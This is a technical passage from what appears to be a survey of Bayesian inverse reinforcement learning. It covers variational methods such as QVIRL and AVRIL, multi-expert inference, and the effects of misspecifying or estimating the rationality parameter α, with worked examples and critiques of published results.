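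The method depends on known experts whose rewards are close to every serious candidate. Suppose that at the junction, people who value the café 1 more than the library turn left 73 per cent of the time, and people who value it 3 more do so 95 per cent of the time. With equally many records of each, the estimate for a gap of 2 is the average, 84 per cent, while the Boltzmann rule with α = 1 gives 88 per cent. This error is small, but filling the gaps between known rewards requires many more experts as the number of unknown rewards grows. Two rewards that differ only by a constant may also be far apart on this measure, even though they predict the same behaviour. Mandyam and colleagues reduce the problem by describing rewards with a few features. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the approach can still handle only very small problems.

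### A distribution over action values

QVIRL, the method proposed in that paper, works with action values and derives the rewards from them, as ValueWalk does, and fits a distribution by optimisation, as AVRIL does. Unlike AVRIL's distribution, QVIRL's covers the action values as well as the rewards.

For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of $Q^*$, along with a short vector. The more similar two pairs' vectors are, the more strongly their action values are correlated. These correlations matter because the learner can infer from the demonstrations how much better one action is than another, but not the general level of the values. It may therefore be very unsure of two action values but quite sure of their difference.

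To get the distribution of a reward, QVIRL needs the distribution of the best action's value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL uses an approximation published by Charles Clark in 1961. It computes the exact mean and variance of the maximum of two variables, treats that maximum as Gaussian, and repeats the step with each remaining variable. If two actions have independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the better of them has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler approximation uses the distribution of whichever action has the higher mean. Both means are 0 in this example, so it would underestimate the value of the next state and overestimate the reward for the action that leads there.

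The probability of an action also has to allow for uncertainty about the values. QVIRL uses the approximation

$$p(a \mid s) \approx \left[\sum_b \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha (\mu_a - \mu_b)}{\sqrt{1 + 3\alpha^2 v_{ab} / \pi^2}}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

where $\mu_a$ is the mean value of action $a$ and $v_{ab}$ is the variance of the difference between the two values. With α = 2 and an expected gap of 1 between two actions, the better one has probability 0.88 if the gap is certain and 0.79 if it has a standard deviation of 1. The training objective adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracts the divergence of the implied rewards from their prior.

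### How accurate is the approximation?

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested the approximation on the 100 random gridworlds used in the last section to compare mean and CVaR policies. It treated samples from ValueWalk as the exact posterior. Well-calibrated 90 per cent intervals should contain the true reward about 90 per cent of the time.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
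|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted action probabilities | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

AVRIL's intervals are clearly too narrow, although the researchers chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to the exact posterior on ten other gridworlds. QVIRL's intervals have almost exactly the right coverage.

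But coverage alone is a weak test here. The true rewards were drawn from the learner's own prior, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have achieved about 90 per cent. The learner observed at most 25 steps in a grid of 64 squares, so many intervals must have stayed close to the prior. The prior alone would give an average log density of about −2.52 per square. If the table's figures are also averages per square, even the exact posterior is only slightly more informative than the prior, and AVRIL is much worse than the prior. QVIRL does less well in the last row of the table, where its predictions of the expert's behaviour were almost as far from the exact ones as AVRIL's.

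QVIRL's printed objective also has a problem that these short demonstrations would hardly reveal. It averages each action's probability over all the action values the learner considers possible and then multiplies the averages, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities for each set of action values first and averages afterwards. The difference matters when the expert doesn't always choose the same action in a given state. Suppose a person turns left in 750 of 1,000 visits to the junction, α = 1, and the prior for the gap between the two rewards has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The exact posterior has a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The printed objective would favour a distribution with a mean of about 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.7, because that also predicts a left turn three times in four while staying closer to the prior. More visits in the same ratio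 would not narrow it. The paper doesn't include this calculation or test this case, but the result suggests that good calibration with five short demonstrations may not hold for a large record of a fallible expert.

### Learning from pixels

QVIRL's main advantage is that it works in environments too large for MCMC. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied it to two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, where the state is a stack of four 84-by-84 greyscale images. Each method learned from 20 recorded games played by a trained network. The comparison included behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, and IQ-Learn, an imitation method that estimates a single set of action values.

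| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log probability of expert's actions (Pong, Space Invaders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.8, −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.4, −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.8, −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.1, −5.2 |

QVIRL's scores are close to IQ-Learn's, with differences within the margin of error. QVIRL predicted the expert's actions in new games much better than the other methods, though part of this advantage comes from averaging over its uncertainty, which keeps it from giving any action an extremely low probability. If the prediction scores are averages per action and the games allowed the usual six actions, guessing at random would score −1.8, better than any of these methods.

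The experiments show that the method can learn a good policy from images, but they can't show whether its uncertainty estimates are right, because nobody can compute the exact posterior for a game of this size. The prior also took some work to design, since it compared images by small patches, movement between frames and overall layout, with weights chosen separately for each game. In continuous environments, QVIRL also requires the user to choose a weight on the divergence from the prior, which Bayes' rule would otherwise determine.

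### Choosing what to observe next

In active learning, the learner uses its uncertainty to request the demonstrations that would help most. Brown and colleagues' rule, described in the last section, selects the state where the policy's possible loss is highest. Another rule selects the demonstration expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most, which is the one with the highest expected information gain. Most such rules need a distribution over action values or policies, which AVRIL doesn't provide.

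*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared three learners that used the information-gain rule on random gridworlds. Each could query the expert from up to 30 starting squares, and the expert responded to each query with five steps. QVIRL learned nearly as much from its queries as ValueWalk did. AVRIL did significantly worse and stopped improving after ten queries, even though the researchers supplied the action values it lacks by drawing rewards from its distribution and solving the MDP for each. An overconfident learner can stop improving in this way because its estimated information gain is low for every state.

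In the spacecraft task, QVIRL started from one full demonstration and could query the expert for ten-step continuations from any of 100 candidate states. Both rules for choosing the state led to substantially better landings than choosing at random. The candidates came from the expert's flights, so they excluded situations a competent pilot would never enter. The queries also required a simulator that could start from any chosen state, which can't be done in a hospital or with a real aircraft.

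### Several experts with different rewards

All these methods assume that the demonstrations share one reward function. If the demonstrations come from people with different goals, a single reward may describe none of them. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) infer the number of reward functions along with the rewards themselves in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, building on Choi and Kim's 2012 method.

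Their prior is a Dirichlet process, under which each new trajectory either joins an existing group, with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with a fresh reward. The sampler alternates between updating the groups and updating their rewards. It reassigns each trajectory based on each group's size and how well the group's reward explains the trajectory, then proposes a small random change to each group's reward and accepts or rejects it as PolicyWalk does. Computing each likelihood still requires planning, so computation time rises with the number of groups as well as the number of trajectories.

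In a 10-by-10 grid with coloured objects, one type of expert sought red objects and avoided blue ones, while the other did the opposite. Given 20 trajectories, the sampler separated the two types perfectly after 500 rounds. When run for only 300 rounds with the same settings, it found three groups and misplaced some trajectories.

Katupilla and Lakshminath also describe the rewards as accurately recovered, but their own error measure doesn't support this. With the weight vectors scaled to length 1, the average distance between true and inferred weights was 1.36. Two perpendicular vectors of that length are 1.41 apart, so the inferred weights pointed in directions nearly unrelated to the true ones. A method that fitted a single reward to all the trajectories had a lower error of 1.19. One possible reason is that the sampler's proposals were too small. With steps of 0.01, a random walk of 500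 rounds typically moves each weight by only about 0.2, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1. The sampler could have sorted the trajectories correctly but run for too few rounds to explore the rewards.

With three types of expert, the sampler found the right number of groups but assigned many trajectories to the wrong ones. It scored 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first grid contained no blue objects, so an expert who loved blue and avoided red could only avoid red, which often looked the same as looking for black. Dividing the work among eight processors made the sampler 4.8 times as fast, but the score for two types of expert fell from 0.80 to 0.14 in runs of 100 rounds. The processors changed their copies of each reward slightly, and the program counted the copies as different groups.

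### Uses with language models

Researchers have also applied AVRIL's objective to language models, where the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts it to alignment and describes a problem with training both networks at once. The reward keeps changing while the action values are still adjusting to it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning fits action values to a fixed reward.

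*X-KD* (Cai and Yuan, 2026) uses AVRIL's objective for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. It treats the teacher's text as demonstrations and adds AVRIL's last two terms to a standard distillation objective, so that the student's implied rewards have to be consistent with a learned reward distribution. It computes action values from the student's token probabilities instead of using a separate network.

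Cai and Yuan tested this with T5 models, which are small by current standards. The teacher had 780 million parameters, and the two students had 77 million and 250 million. The smaller student scored 13.81 on summarising news articles, compared with 13.62 for the best-matched standard method, and 26.73 on translating English into German, compared with 26.61. Both methods scored 12.35 per cent on school mathematics problems. The larger student gained between 0.06 and 0.18 points over the standard method on the three tasks. Cai and Yuan report that the results are sensitive to λ.

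The gains are small, and the scores measure only the quality of the student's text. The extra terms may have helped simply by making the student's predictions more consistent from one token to the next. The scores don't depend on whether the reward distribution resembles the true posterior, so they are not evidence that the distribution describes what the teacher model was trained to do.

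## When α is set wrongly

Most of the methods described so far need a value for α, but nobody knows the true one. Two papers seem to contradict each other about the effect of assuming a wrong value α̂. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes any positive α̂ can still rank all policies correctly, so the error does no harm. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that too high a value can have "dire effects", while too low a value does little harm.

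### Why any α̂ can give the right ranking

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when a learner is robust to a wrong model of the expert. They assume that the learner knows the expert's whole policy, as it would after unlimited observation, and looks for a reward function that would produce exactly this policy if the learner's model of the expert were right. Robustness requires that at least one such reward function exists, since otherwise the observed behaviour would be impossible under the model. It also requires that every such reward function is equivalent to the true one, which for the theorem below means that it ranks all policies in the same order.

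The Boltzmann model meets the first condition at any α̂, as long as the expert takes every action with positive probability. The learner can set the action values to $\log \pi(a \mid s) / \hat\alpha$ and use the Bellman equation to find a reward function that produces them.

For the second condition, suppose the true reward function is $R$ and the expert's true parameter is α. Because $Q^*$ scales with the rewards,

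$$\hat\alpha\, Q^*\Big(s, a, \frac{\alpha}{\hat\alpha} R\Big) = \alpha\, Q^*(s, a, R)$$

The right-hand side determines the expert's choices, and the left-hand side determines what the learner would predict if the reward were $(\alpha/\hat\alpha)R$. The two agree for every action in every state, so the true reward multiplied by $\alpha/\hat\alpha$ fits the expert's policy perfectly. As explained earlier, all reward functions that fit it perfectly rank policies in the same order. Multiplying $R$ by $\alpha/\hat\alpha$ doesn't change its ranking, so they all rank policies as $R$ does. This is the core of Theorem 57 in Skalse and Abate.

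Suppose the person at the junction values the café 1 more than the library and turns left 75 per cent of the time. The true α is then $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. A learner that assumes α̂ = 5 will infer a gap of 0.22, and one that assumes α̂ = 0.1 will infer a gap of 11, though both will conclude that the café is better.

The theorem also allows the true α to depend on the reward function. For example, an expert can choose more carefully when the rewards are larger, as long as α is the same in every state. By this standard, the Boltzmann model is not robust to any other kind of error. The same result holds for experts who follow the softmax over $Q_{soft}$, because $Q_{soft}$ scales in the same way when α changes to match.

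### Testing wrong values in a gridworld

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested wrong values of α on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had one of four colours, and the walk ended at a goal in the bottom right corner. A reward function gave each colour a number, and the squares of the four numbers had to sum to 1. The researchers used 1,000 candidate reward functions to cover the possibilities, which let them compute the posterior exactly. Moves had a noise level of 0.1.

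The learner received five pieces of feedback, all of one type. A demonstration was a path through the grid, with probabilities given by the softmax over $Q_{soft}$. The printed formula for the soft values lacks a factor of 1/α, so if the experiments used the formula as printed, α and the size of the rewards would trade off only approximately. In a comparison, the simulated person chose the better of two paths. In an emergency stop, the person watched the robot follow a path and chose when to halt it. The formulas for comparisons and stops apply the Boltzmann rule to the total reward of each option.

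The learner then planned with the posterior mean. The researchers measured its regret under the true reward:

$$\text{regret} = 1 - \frac{G_{inferred} - G_{random}}{G_{true} - G_{random}}$$

Here $G_{inferred}$ is the return of the learner's policy, $G_{random}$ that of a random policy, and $G_{true}$ that of the best policy. Regret is 0 when the learner's policy does as well as the best policy and 1 when it does no better than a random one.

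The experiment compared three learners. The default learner assumed α̂ = 1, and the oracle knew the true α. The fitted learner was first given five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, and it used the α̂ that made this feedback most probable. Its average error in α was about 0.05 for each type of feedback.

When the simulated person chose very noisily, the default learner had much higher regret than the fitted learner, which did about as well as the oracle. When the true α was above 1, making the default too low, all three had similar regret.

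A default of 1 is a fairly strong assumption in this grid, because small differences in reward add up along a path.

When the researchers instead measured the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards, setting α̂ too low also did harm. They cite added constants as an explanation, which is one of the reasons Arora and Doshi gave for distrusting this measure. The width of the posterior may also contribute. The average of many vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, and it gets shorter as they spread out. A low α̂ leaves the posterior wide, so the mean could point in the right direction and still be too short. If the colours are the only source of reward, shortening the vector doesn't change the best policy.

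### People with systematic biases

The researchers also simulated people whose errors were systematic as well as random. A myopic person discounted the future too heavily. A person with an extremal bias paid too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience. An optimist overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and a pessimist underestimated it. Each person applied the Boltzmann rule with α = 1 to these distorted values. The default learner therefore had the right α but the wrong values, while the oracle in these tests knew the exact bias.

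For demonstrations, fitting α̂ reduced regret under myopia and the extremal bias but not under optimism. The oracle often did much better than the fitted learner. With myopia and the extremal bias combined, the default learner had a regret of 0.37, the fitted learner 0.11 and the oracle 0.05, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons but made little difference for myopic emergency stops. In a three-lane driving simulator, fitting helped under both myopia and the extremal bias.

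The researchers then changed the default value of α̂ for myopic demonstrations. The default learner came closer to the other two with α̂ = 0.5 and fell further behind with α̂ = 5. This supports the researchers' explanation that the default learner had trusted the biased person's choices too much.

Fitting failed when the Boltzmann model's predictions were about equally far from the biased behaviour for every candidate reward, because the learner then couldn't tell which candidate was right. With extreme optimism or pessimism, none of the candidates explained the behaviour well, while with extreme myopia, where the person's discount factor was 0.1, all of them did.

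### Choosing what to ask

A learner that chooses its questions by expected information gain also needs α̂ to choose them, because the gain depends on how reliably the learner expects the person to answer.

In the gridworld, demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback only when the person was reliable, even though a demonstration is chosen from all possible paths. When the person was unreliable, comparisons gave more information, even with the same α for both types. The researchers explain this with a small model in which many options reveal little about the person's reward. When α is low, someone giving a demonstration often picks one of these options. A comparison can exclude them by offering only two revealing options. However, the learner may ask about a difference that doesn't matter to this person, which becomes more likely as the number of possible preferences grows.

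In one simulation, the true α was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the right values to choose questions was particularly important in this case, because a learner with the default values underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons. In another simulation, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the learner assumed 10 for all three. The values used to interpret the answers mattered more this time, because a learner with the wrong values still asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable type, but treated them as more reliable than they were.

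Seven people aged 21 to 58 then each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, spread over five reward functions shown on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep going in the same direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time to look at two finished paths. The researchers tested the learner on one reward function at a time, using the person's feedback on the other four to fit α̂.

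Fitting α̂ rather than setting it to 1 reduced regret when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), where people chose almost optimally. The standard errors treat the 35 trials as independent, but the trials came from only seven people, and those from the same person are likely to be similar. If the significance tests did the same, the p-values are too low. The study shows that fitting can help with real mistakes on a difficult interface, but not that people's demonstrations usually have an α below 1.

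### When the right reward is not on the list

The theorem applies to a learner that knows the whole policy and can choose a reward of any size. The gridworld learner had only five pieces of feedback, and its candidate rewards all had length 1. If α̂ was wrong, the true reward multiplied by α/α̂ did not have length 1, so it was not among the candidates. Adding a constant could sometimes produce a similar reward of length 1, but in this grid a constant also changes behaviour, because it affects how soon the person wants to reach the goal.

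The junction shows that a fixed list of candidates can mislead the learner even with unlimited data. Take the three candidates from the earlier example, in which the person prefers the café by 1, prefers the library by 1, or is indifferent. The person does prefer the café by 1 and turns left 75 per cent of the time. The average log-likelihood per visit is then

$$0.75\,\hat\alpha - \log\big(1 + e^{\hat\alpha}\big) \quad \text{for the café, and} \quad -\log 2 \quad \text{for indifference}$$

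The two are equal at α̂ ≈ 2.44. Below this value the posterior converges on the truth as visits accumulate, and above it the posterior converges on indifference. The table gives the probability that the person prefers the café when exactly three quarters of the turns are to the left:

| α̂ | After 40 visits | After 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | more than 0.99 |
| 1.10 (the true value) | 0.99 | more than 0.99 |
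| 2 | 0.93 | more than 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| 5 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

A learner with α̂ = 0.1 needs more data but reaches the right answer, while one with α̂ = 5 becomes more certain of the wrong answer with every few visits. According to the theorem, the second learner would choose a reward with a gap of 0.22, but that reward isn't among the three candidates, and indifference is the closest of them.

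This mistake wouldn't cause any regret, because the posterior mean still slightly favours the café, as it did after four visits. But suppose the list contains only the true reward and a slight preference for the library (a gap of 0.1). Above α̂ ≈ 2.9, the learner converges on the library. With α̂ = 5, the odds for the library are about 5 to 1 after four visits and 12 million to 1 after 40. The apprentice then turns right, although the person went to the café three times out of four. The learner favours the library because each right turn would be a serious mistake for someone who strongly prefers the café, while each left turn would be only a small mistake for someone who slightly prefers the library.

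In an appendix, Skalse and Abate claim that their robustness results hold under any restriction on the set of reward functions (Theorem 82). The junction with three candidates is a counterexample. With α̂ = 5, the candidates predict that the person turns left 99.3, 50 or 0.7 per cent of the time, so none reproduces the 75 per cent that their definition requires. They assume in the proof that a model that can reproduce the policy when all rewards are allowed can still do so with a smaller set. For errors in α, this is true if the set contains every positive multiple of each reward in it. Weighted sums of features meet this condition as long as the weights have no fixed size or bound.

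Even when the prior allows rewards of every size, a wrong α can mislead the learner if it has little data. Suppose the learner has good reason to expect the person to prefer the café, and its prior for the gap is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. It then sees the person turn right once, by mistake. With the true α of 1.10, the posterior mean of the gap falls to 0.36, so the apprentice still goes to the café. With α̂ = 5, it falls to −0.39 and the apprentice goes to the library. Seeing more visits would correct this error, because the prior includes the gap of 0.22 that fits the person's behaviour at α̂ = 5.

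### Rewards beyond the allowed range

When α̂ is too low, the learner needs larger rewards to explain the same behaviour. With a Gaussian prior, the main effect is that the learner needs more data to reach those larger values. If the prior for the gap at the junction has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and α̂ = 0.1, the most probable gap is about 2.9 after 40 visits and 10.6 after 4,000, and it approaches 11 as visits increase.

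A bounded prior may exclude the rewards needed. With rewards between −1 and 1 and α̂ = 0.1, the person would turn left at most 55 per cent of the time under any allowed reward. As data accumulate, the estimate moves to the edge of the range, with the café at 1 and the library at −1, and stays there. This happens at any α̂ below about 0.55.

The learner can still tell which option the person prefers at a single junction, but it can no longer compare the strengths of different preferences. Suppose the same person also chooses the cinema over the gym nine times in ten, so this preference is twice as strong as the one for the café. With α̂ = 0.1, the learner would need reward gaps of 11 and 22 to explain the two sets of choices, but the bound reduces both to 2. An apprentice choosing between an outing to the café and the gym and one to the library and the cinema will therefore rate them equally,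 although the person would get 1 more unit of reward from the second.

### The argument for erring low

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* advises learners to err on the low side when they can't estimate α accurately. It supports this advice with three propositions, and the first two are false as stated.

Even when a person always chooses optimally, a reward with a wider gap between the options than the true one can explain the choice better. Suppose someone picks a red square over a blue one because red is worth 0.8 and blue 0.6. With α̂ = 1, this reward gives the choice a probability of 0.55. A reward of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue also has length 1 and gives the choice a probability of 0.80. This contradicts Proposition 1, according to which the true reward has the highest likelihood at every α̂ if the person always chooses optimally. The proof uses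 only the numerator of the softmax, $\exp(\hat\alpha\, r(c))$, without the normaliser. It also assumes that the true reward must explain the choice best because the chosen option is the best one under that reward.

This matters because the researchers use the proposition to argue that a low α̂ is still a good choice when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose such a person slightly prefers the café to the library and the cinema to the gym, with a reward gap of 0.2 each, and always chooses the one they prefer. The learner considers this reward and one other, under which the person prefers the café by 2 and the gym by 0.2. For one visit to the café and one to the cinema, the likelihoods with α̂ = 1 are 0.30 for the true reward and 0.40 for the other. After 20 visits to each place, the wrong reward is more than 200 times as probable, so the learner infers that the person prefers the gym,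 where they have never been. To favour the true reward, it would need an α̂ above about 2.4.

If a person chooses the best of $k$ options, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at least $1/k$. Zero reward gives it exactly $1/k$, so optimal choices never favor zero reward over the true reward.

The learner doesn't always become more confident as α̂ increases, although Proposition 2 states that it does. The proof compares only α̂ = 0, where the posterior equals the prior, with the limit of very large α̂, where rewards that make the observed choice a mistake are ruled out. It doesn't show that confidence keeps rising between the two, or that any rewards have to be ruled out. Suppose two equally likely candidates both favour the observed choice, one by a gap of 10 and the other by 0.1. The probability of the first candidate is 0.50 at α̂ = 0, rises to 0.66 at α̂ = 0.5, then falls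 to 0.58 at α̂ = 10 and back to 0.50 at α̂ = 100. A very high α̂ leaves this learner as uncertain as it was before the observation, because both candidates predict the choice almost perfectly.

Proposition 3 states that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as α̂ increases. The proof gives a correct upper bound of $\exp(-\hat\alpha\,\delta)$, where δ is how much worse the chosen option was than the best one. But the likelihood itself can rise at first if the person picks a good option over a terrible one. For example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and −5, the probability of picking the second option is 0.33 at α̂ = 0, 0.47 at α̂ = 1, and below 0.01 at α̂ = 50.

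A high α̂ is dangerous when the expert makes mistakes because, by Proposition 3, a single mistake can rule out the true reward. Lowering α̂ reduces the weight of every observation, but this is usually the smaller risk when an unreliable person has given only a few pieces of feedback. The gridworld experiments support lowering α̂ in that setting.

The advice is weaker when the expert is reliable and the record is long. A low α̂ can then lead the learner to a wrong reward with a wide gap, or to the edge of a bounded prior. A low α̂ can also lead a learner that chooses its own questions to ask the wrong ones. Including each candidate reward at several scales helps when α is uncertain.

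## Estimating α, and experts whose errors are not random

A learner that doesn't know α can infer it along with the reward. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that α belongs among the unknowns, but they set this aside and treat it as given. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis gave α a prior of its own in 2011. The posterior then covers both unknowns:

$$p(R, \alpha \mid D) \propto p(R)\, p(\alpha) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i, b, R)\big)}$$

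Averaging over α gives a distribution over rewards alone. Treating α as unknown adds little computation to a sampler such as PolicyWalk, because $Q^*$ doesn't depend on α and the learner can try a new α without solving the MDP again.

Inferring α prevents one of the failures described in the last section. An observer who assumed α̂ = 5 considered only two rewards, the true one, which favors the café by 1, and another that favors the library by 0.1, and chose the second. If the observer instead treats α values of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 as equally likely, 40 visits, three-quarters of them to the café, give odds of about 220 to 1 for the true reward. That reward explains the visits well when α = 1, whereas someone who prefers the library would choose the café less than half the time at any positive α.

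### Why α needs a fixed reward scale

Joint inference worked in that example because the list fixed the size of each preference. When rewards can have any size, the demonstrations determine only the product αR. Suppose unlimited observations have shown that α times the gap between café and library is $c = \ln 3$. The posterior for α is then

$$p(\alpha \mid D) \propto p(\alpha)\, \frac{1}{\alpha}\, p_{gap}\Big(\frac{c}{\alpha}\Big)$$

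where $p_{gap}$ is the prior density of the gap. Only $c$ comes from the data. Say that α is equally likely in advance to be 1 or 5. If the prior for the gap is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior probability that α = 5 is 0.26. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it is above 0.9999. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the learner's confident estimate of α comes from the scale it assumed for the rewards.

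### Calibration on a known reward

The learner can fix the scale by watching the expert pursue a reward it already knows. For a known $R$, the log-likelihood has at most one peak as α varies. At the peak, the actions the expert chose have the same total value as the model expects:

$$\sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i, R) = \sum_i \sum_b p(b \mid s_i, R, \alpha)\, Q^*(s_i, b, R)$$

If the expert always picked the best action, the likelihood keeps rising with α, so the learner needs a prior on α to get a finite estimate.

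For example, an experimenter could pay the person at the junction £1 more for pressing one button than another. If they press the better-paid button 73 per cent of the time, α is 1 per pound. If they then go to the café rather than the library three times in four, the café is worth about £1.10 more to them. With choices this simple, estimating α with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 500 presses.

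The method assumes that α carries over from the calibration task to the task of interest, but a person may press buttons carelessly in the first and think hard about where to spend the afternoon in the second. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, make a similar assumption about a person's whole way of planning, and call it strong because people may use different heuristics for different tasks. Calibration also requires a known reward, and Chan and colleagues point out that an experimenter can't observe what a person really wants. Someone paid to press a button may also be trying to finish quickly, in which case the assumed reward would be wrong.

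### When α varies

Experts who share a reward function may differ in reliability, so the learner can give each expert $j$ a separate parameter $\alpha_j$ and multiply the likelihoods as before. The demonstrations then determine the ratios between these parameters, though still not their common scale. If one person turns left at the junction 75 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, their log-odds are 1.10 and 2.94, so the second person's α is 2.7 times as large. When the two disagree about an unfamiliar choice, the learner should give the second person's opinion more weight. This assumes that they want the same things, because the person who turns left more often might instead like the café more.

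α may also vary from one choice to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate α for each comparison when training a language model on human preferences. They want to reduce the influence of cognitive biases, such as the one in the well-known Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken and was active in social causes as a student. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. In their method, a language model estimates the probability $D_f$ that a bias influenced the annotator's choice, and

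$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-k(\theta - D_f)\big)}$$

where θ is the probability of bias at which α falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. α is close to 1 when bias is unlikely and close to 0 when it is likely.

They simulated annotators who preferred a biased answer to the correct one three times out of four, and trained a model on the results. On 2,900 test questions covering 29 biases, the model gave the correct answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training. When they used the same α for every comparison, accuracy fell to about 1.8 per cent, whatever value they chose.

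A short calculation (not in their paper) explains why every fixed value of α failed. Let $g$ be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, and let the learner use $\alpha_u$ for the one comparison that favours the correct answer and $\alpha_b$ for each of the three that favour the biased one. At $g = 0$, the slope of the log-likelihood is $(\alpha_u - 3\alpha_b)/2$. The log-likelihood has only one peak, so the learner prefers the correct answer if $\alpha_u$ is more than three times $\alpha_b$. With a single α, the slope is $-\alpha$, so the learner prefers the biased answer for any positive α.

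This use of α no longer models how people choose, because α depends on which answer the annotator picked, so the probabilities of the two answers needn't sum to 1. With $g = 2$, $\alpha_u = 1$ and $\alpha_b = 0.1$, they are 0.88 and 0.45. As with the missing normaliser in the 2007 likelihood, the learner can raise the total by choosing a particular kind of reward, here one that favours the unbiased answer. The method therefore assumes that unbiased answers are better. That seems right for the Linda problem, but Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic.

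The results also depend on how well the judge recognises each bias. The method improved on a fixed α by more than 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it identified with less than 55 per cent accuracy.

### Errors with a direction

Lowering α models the expert as making more mistakes, but it doesn't specify which mistakes. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long a task will take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. A Boltzmann learner can attribute the missed deadline to noise, but noise is as likely to make someone too cautious as too optimistic, so the learner has no reason to infer that the student wanted to finish earlier rather than later.

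To study such errors, Chan and colleagues simulated people who plan with an altered Bellman equation:

| Simulated error | Change to the Bellman equation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Averages over actions, with more weight on better ones, instead of taking the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Raises each transition probability to a power $n$ and rescales |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\omega \times \text{value}}$ and rescales |
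| Loss aversion | Compresses large rewards and multiplies losses by a constant |
| Focus on extremes | Replaces the sum of rewards with something closer to their maximum |
| Myopia | Uses a lower discount factor, or plans only $h$ steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and more gently later |

The experiments used the random MDPs described in the section on α. After 30 observed steps, every type of error except loss aversion had at least one setting at which a learner that knew the error inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational expert. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control with $n = 0.1$. Despite the name, a value of $n$ below 1 means that the person underestimates their control over events.

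An error can help the learner infer the reward. Suppose a person can have a snack now, worth 1, or a meal three steps later, worth $x$. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the meal is the better choice if $x$ is above 1.37. A rational person therefore chooses the meal whether $x$ is 2 or 3, and the learner can't tell the two values apart. An impatient person with a discount factor of 0.7 takes the snack if $x = 2$ and waits for the meal if $x = 3$. But impatience can also hide information. If the candidates were 1.2 and 2, the rational person's choice would distinguish them, while the impatient person would take the snack in both cases. Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each error with rationality, so they showed that a known bias can be more informative, but not that it usually is.

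They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four. The learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 it would get by guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690. At this shorter horizon, a driver whose reward function gave enough weight to speed overtook by going off the road, which revealed its preference for speed.

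### The cost of assuming Boltzmann noise

The learner gains this information only if its model of the expert includes the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed Boltzmann noise with α = 10 for every simulated person, its inferences were much worse, and sometimes worse than the prior alone.

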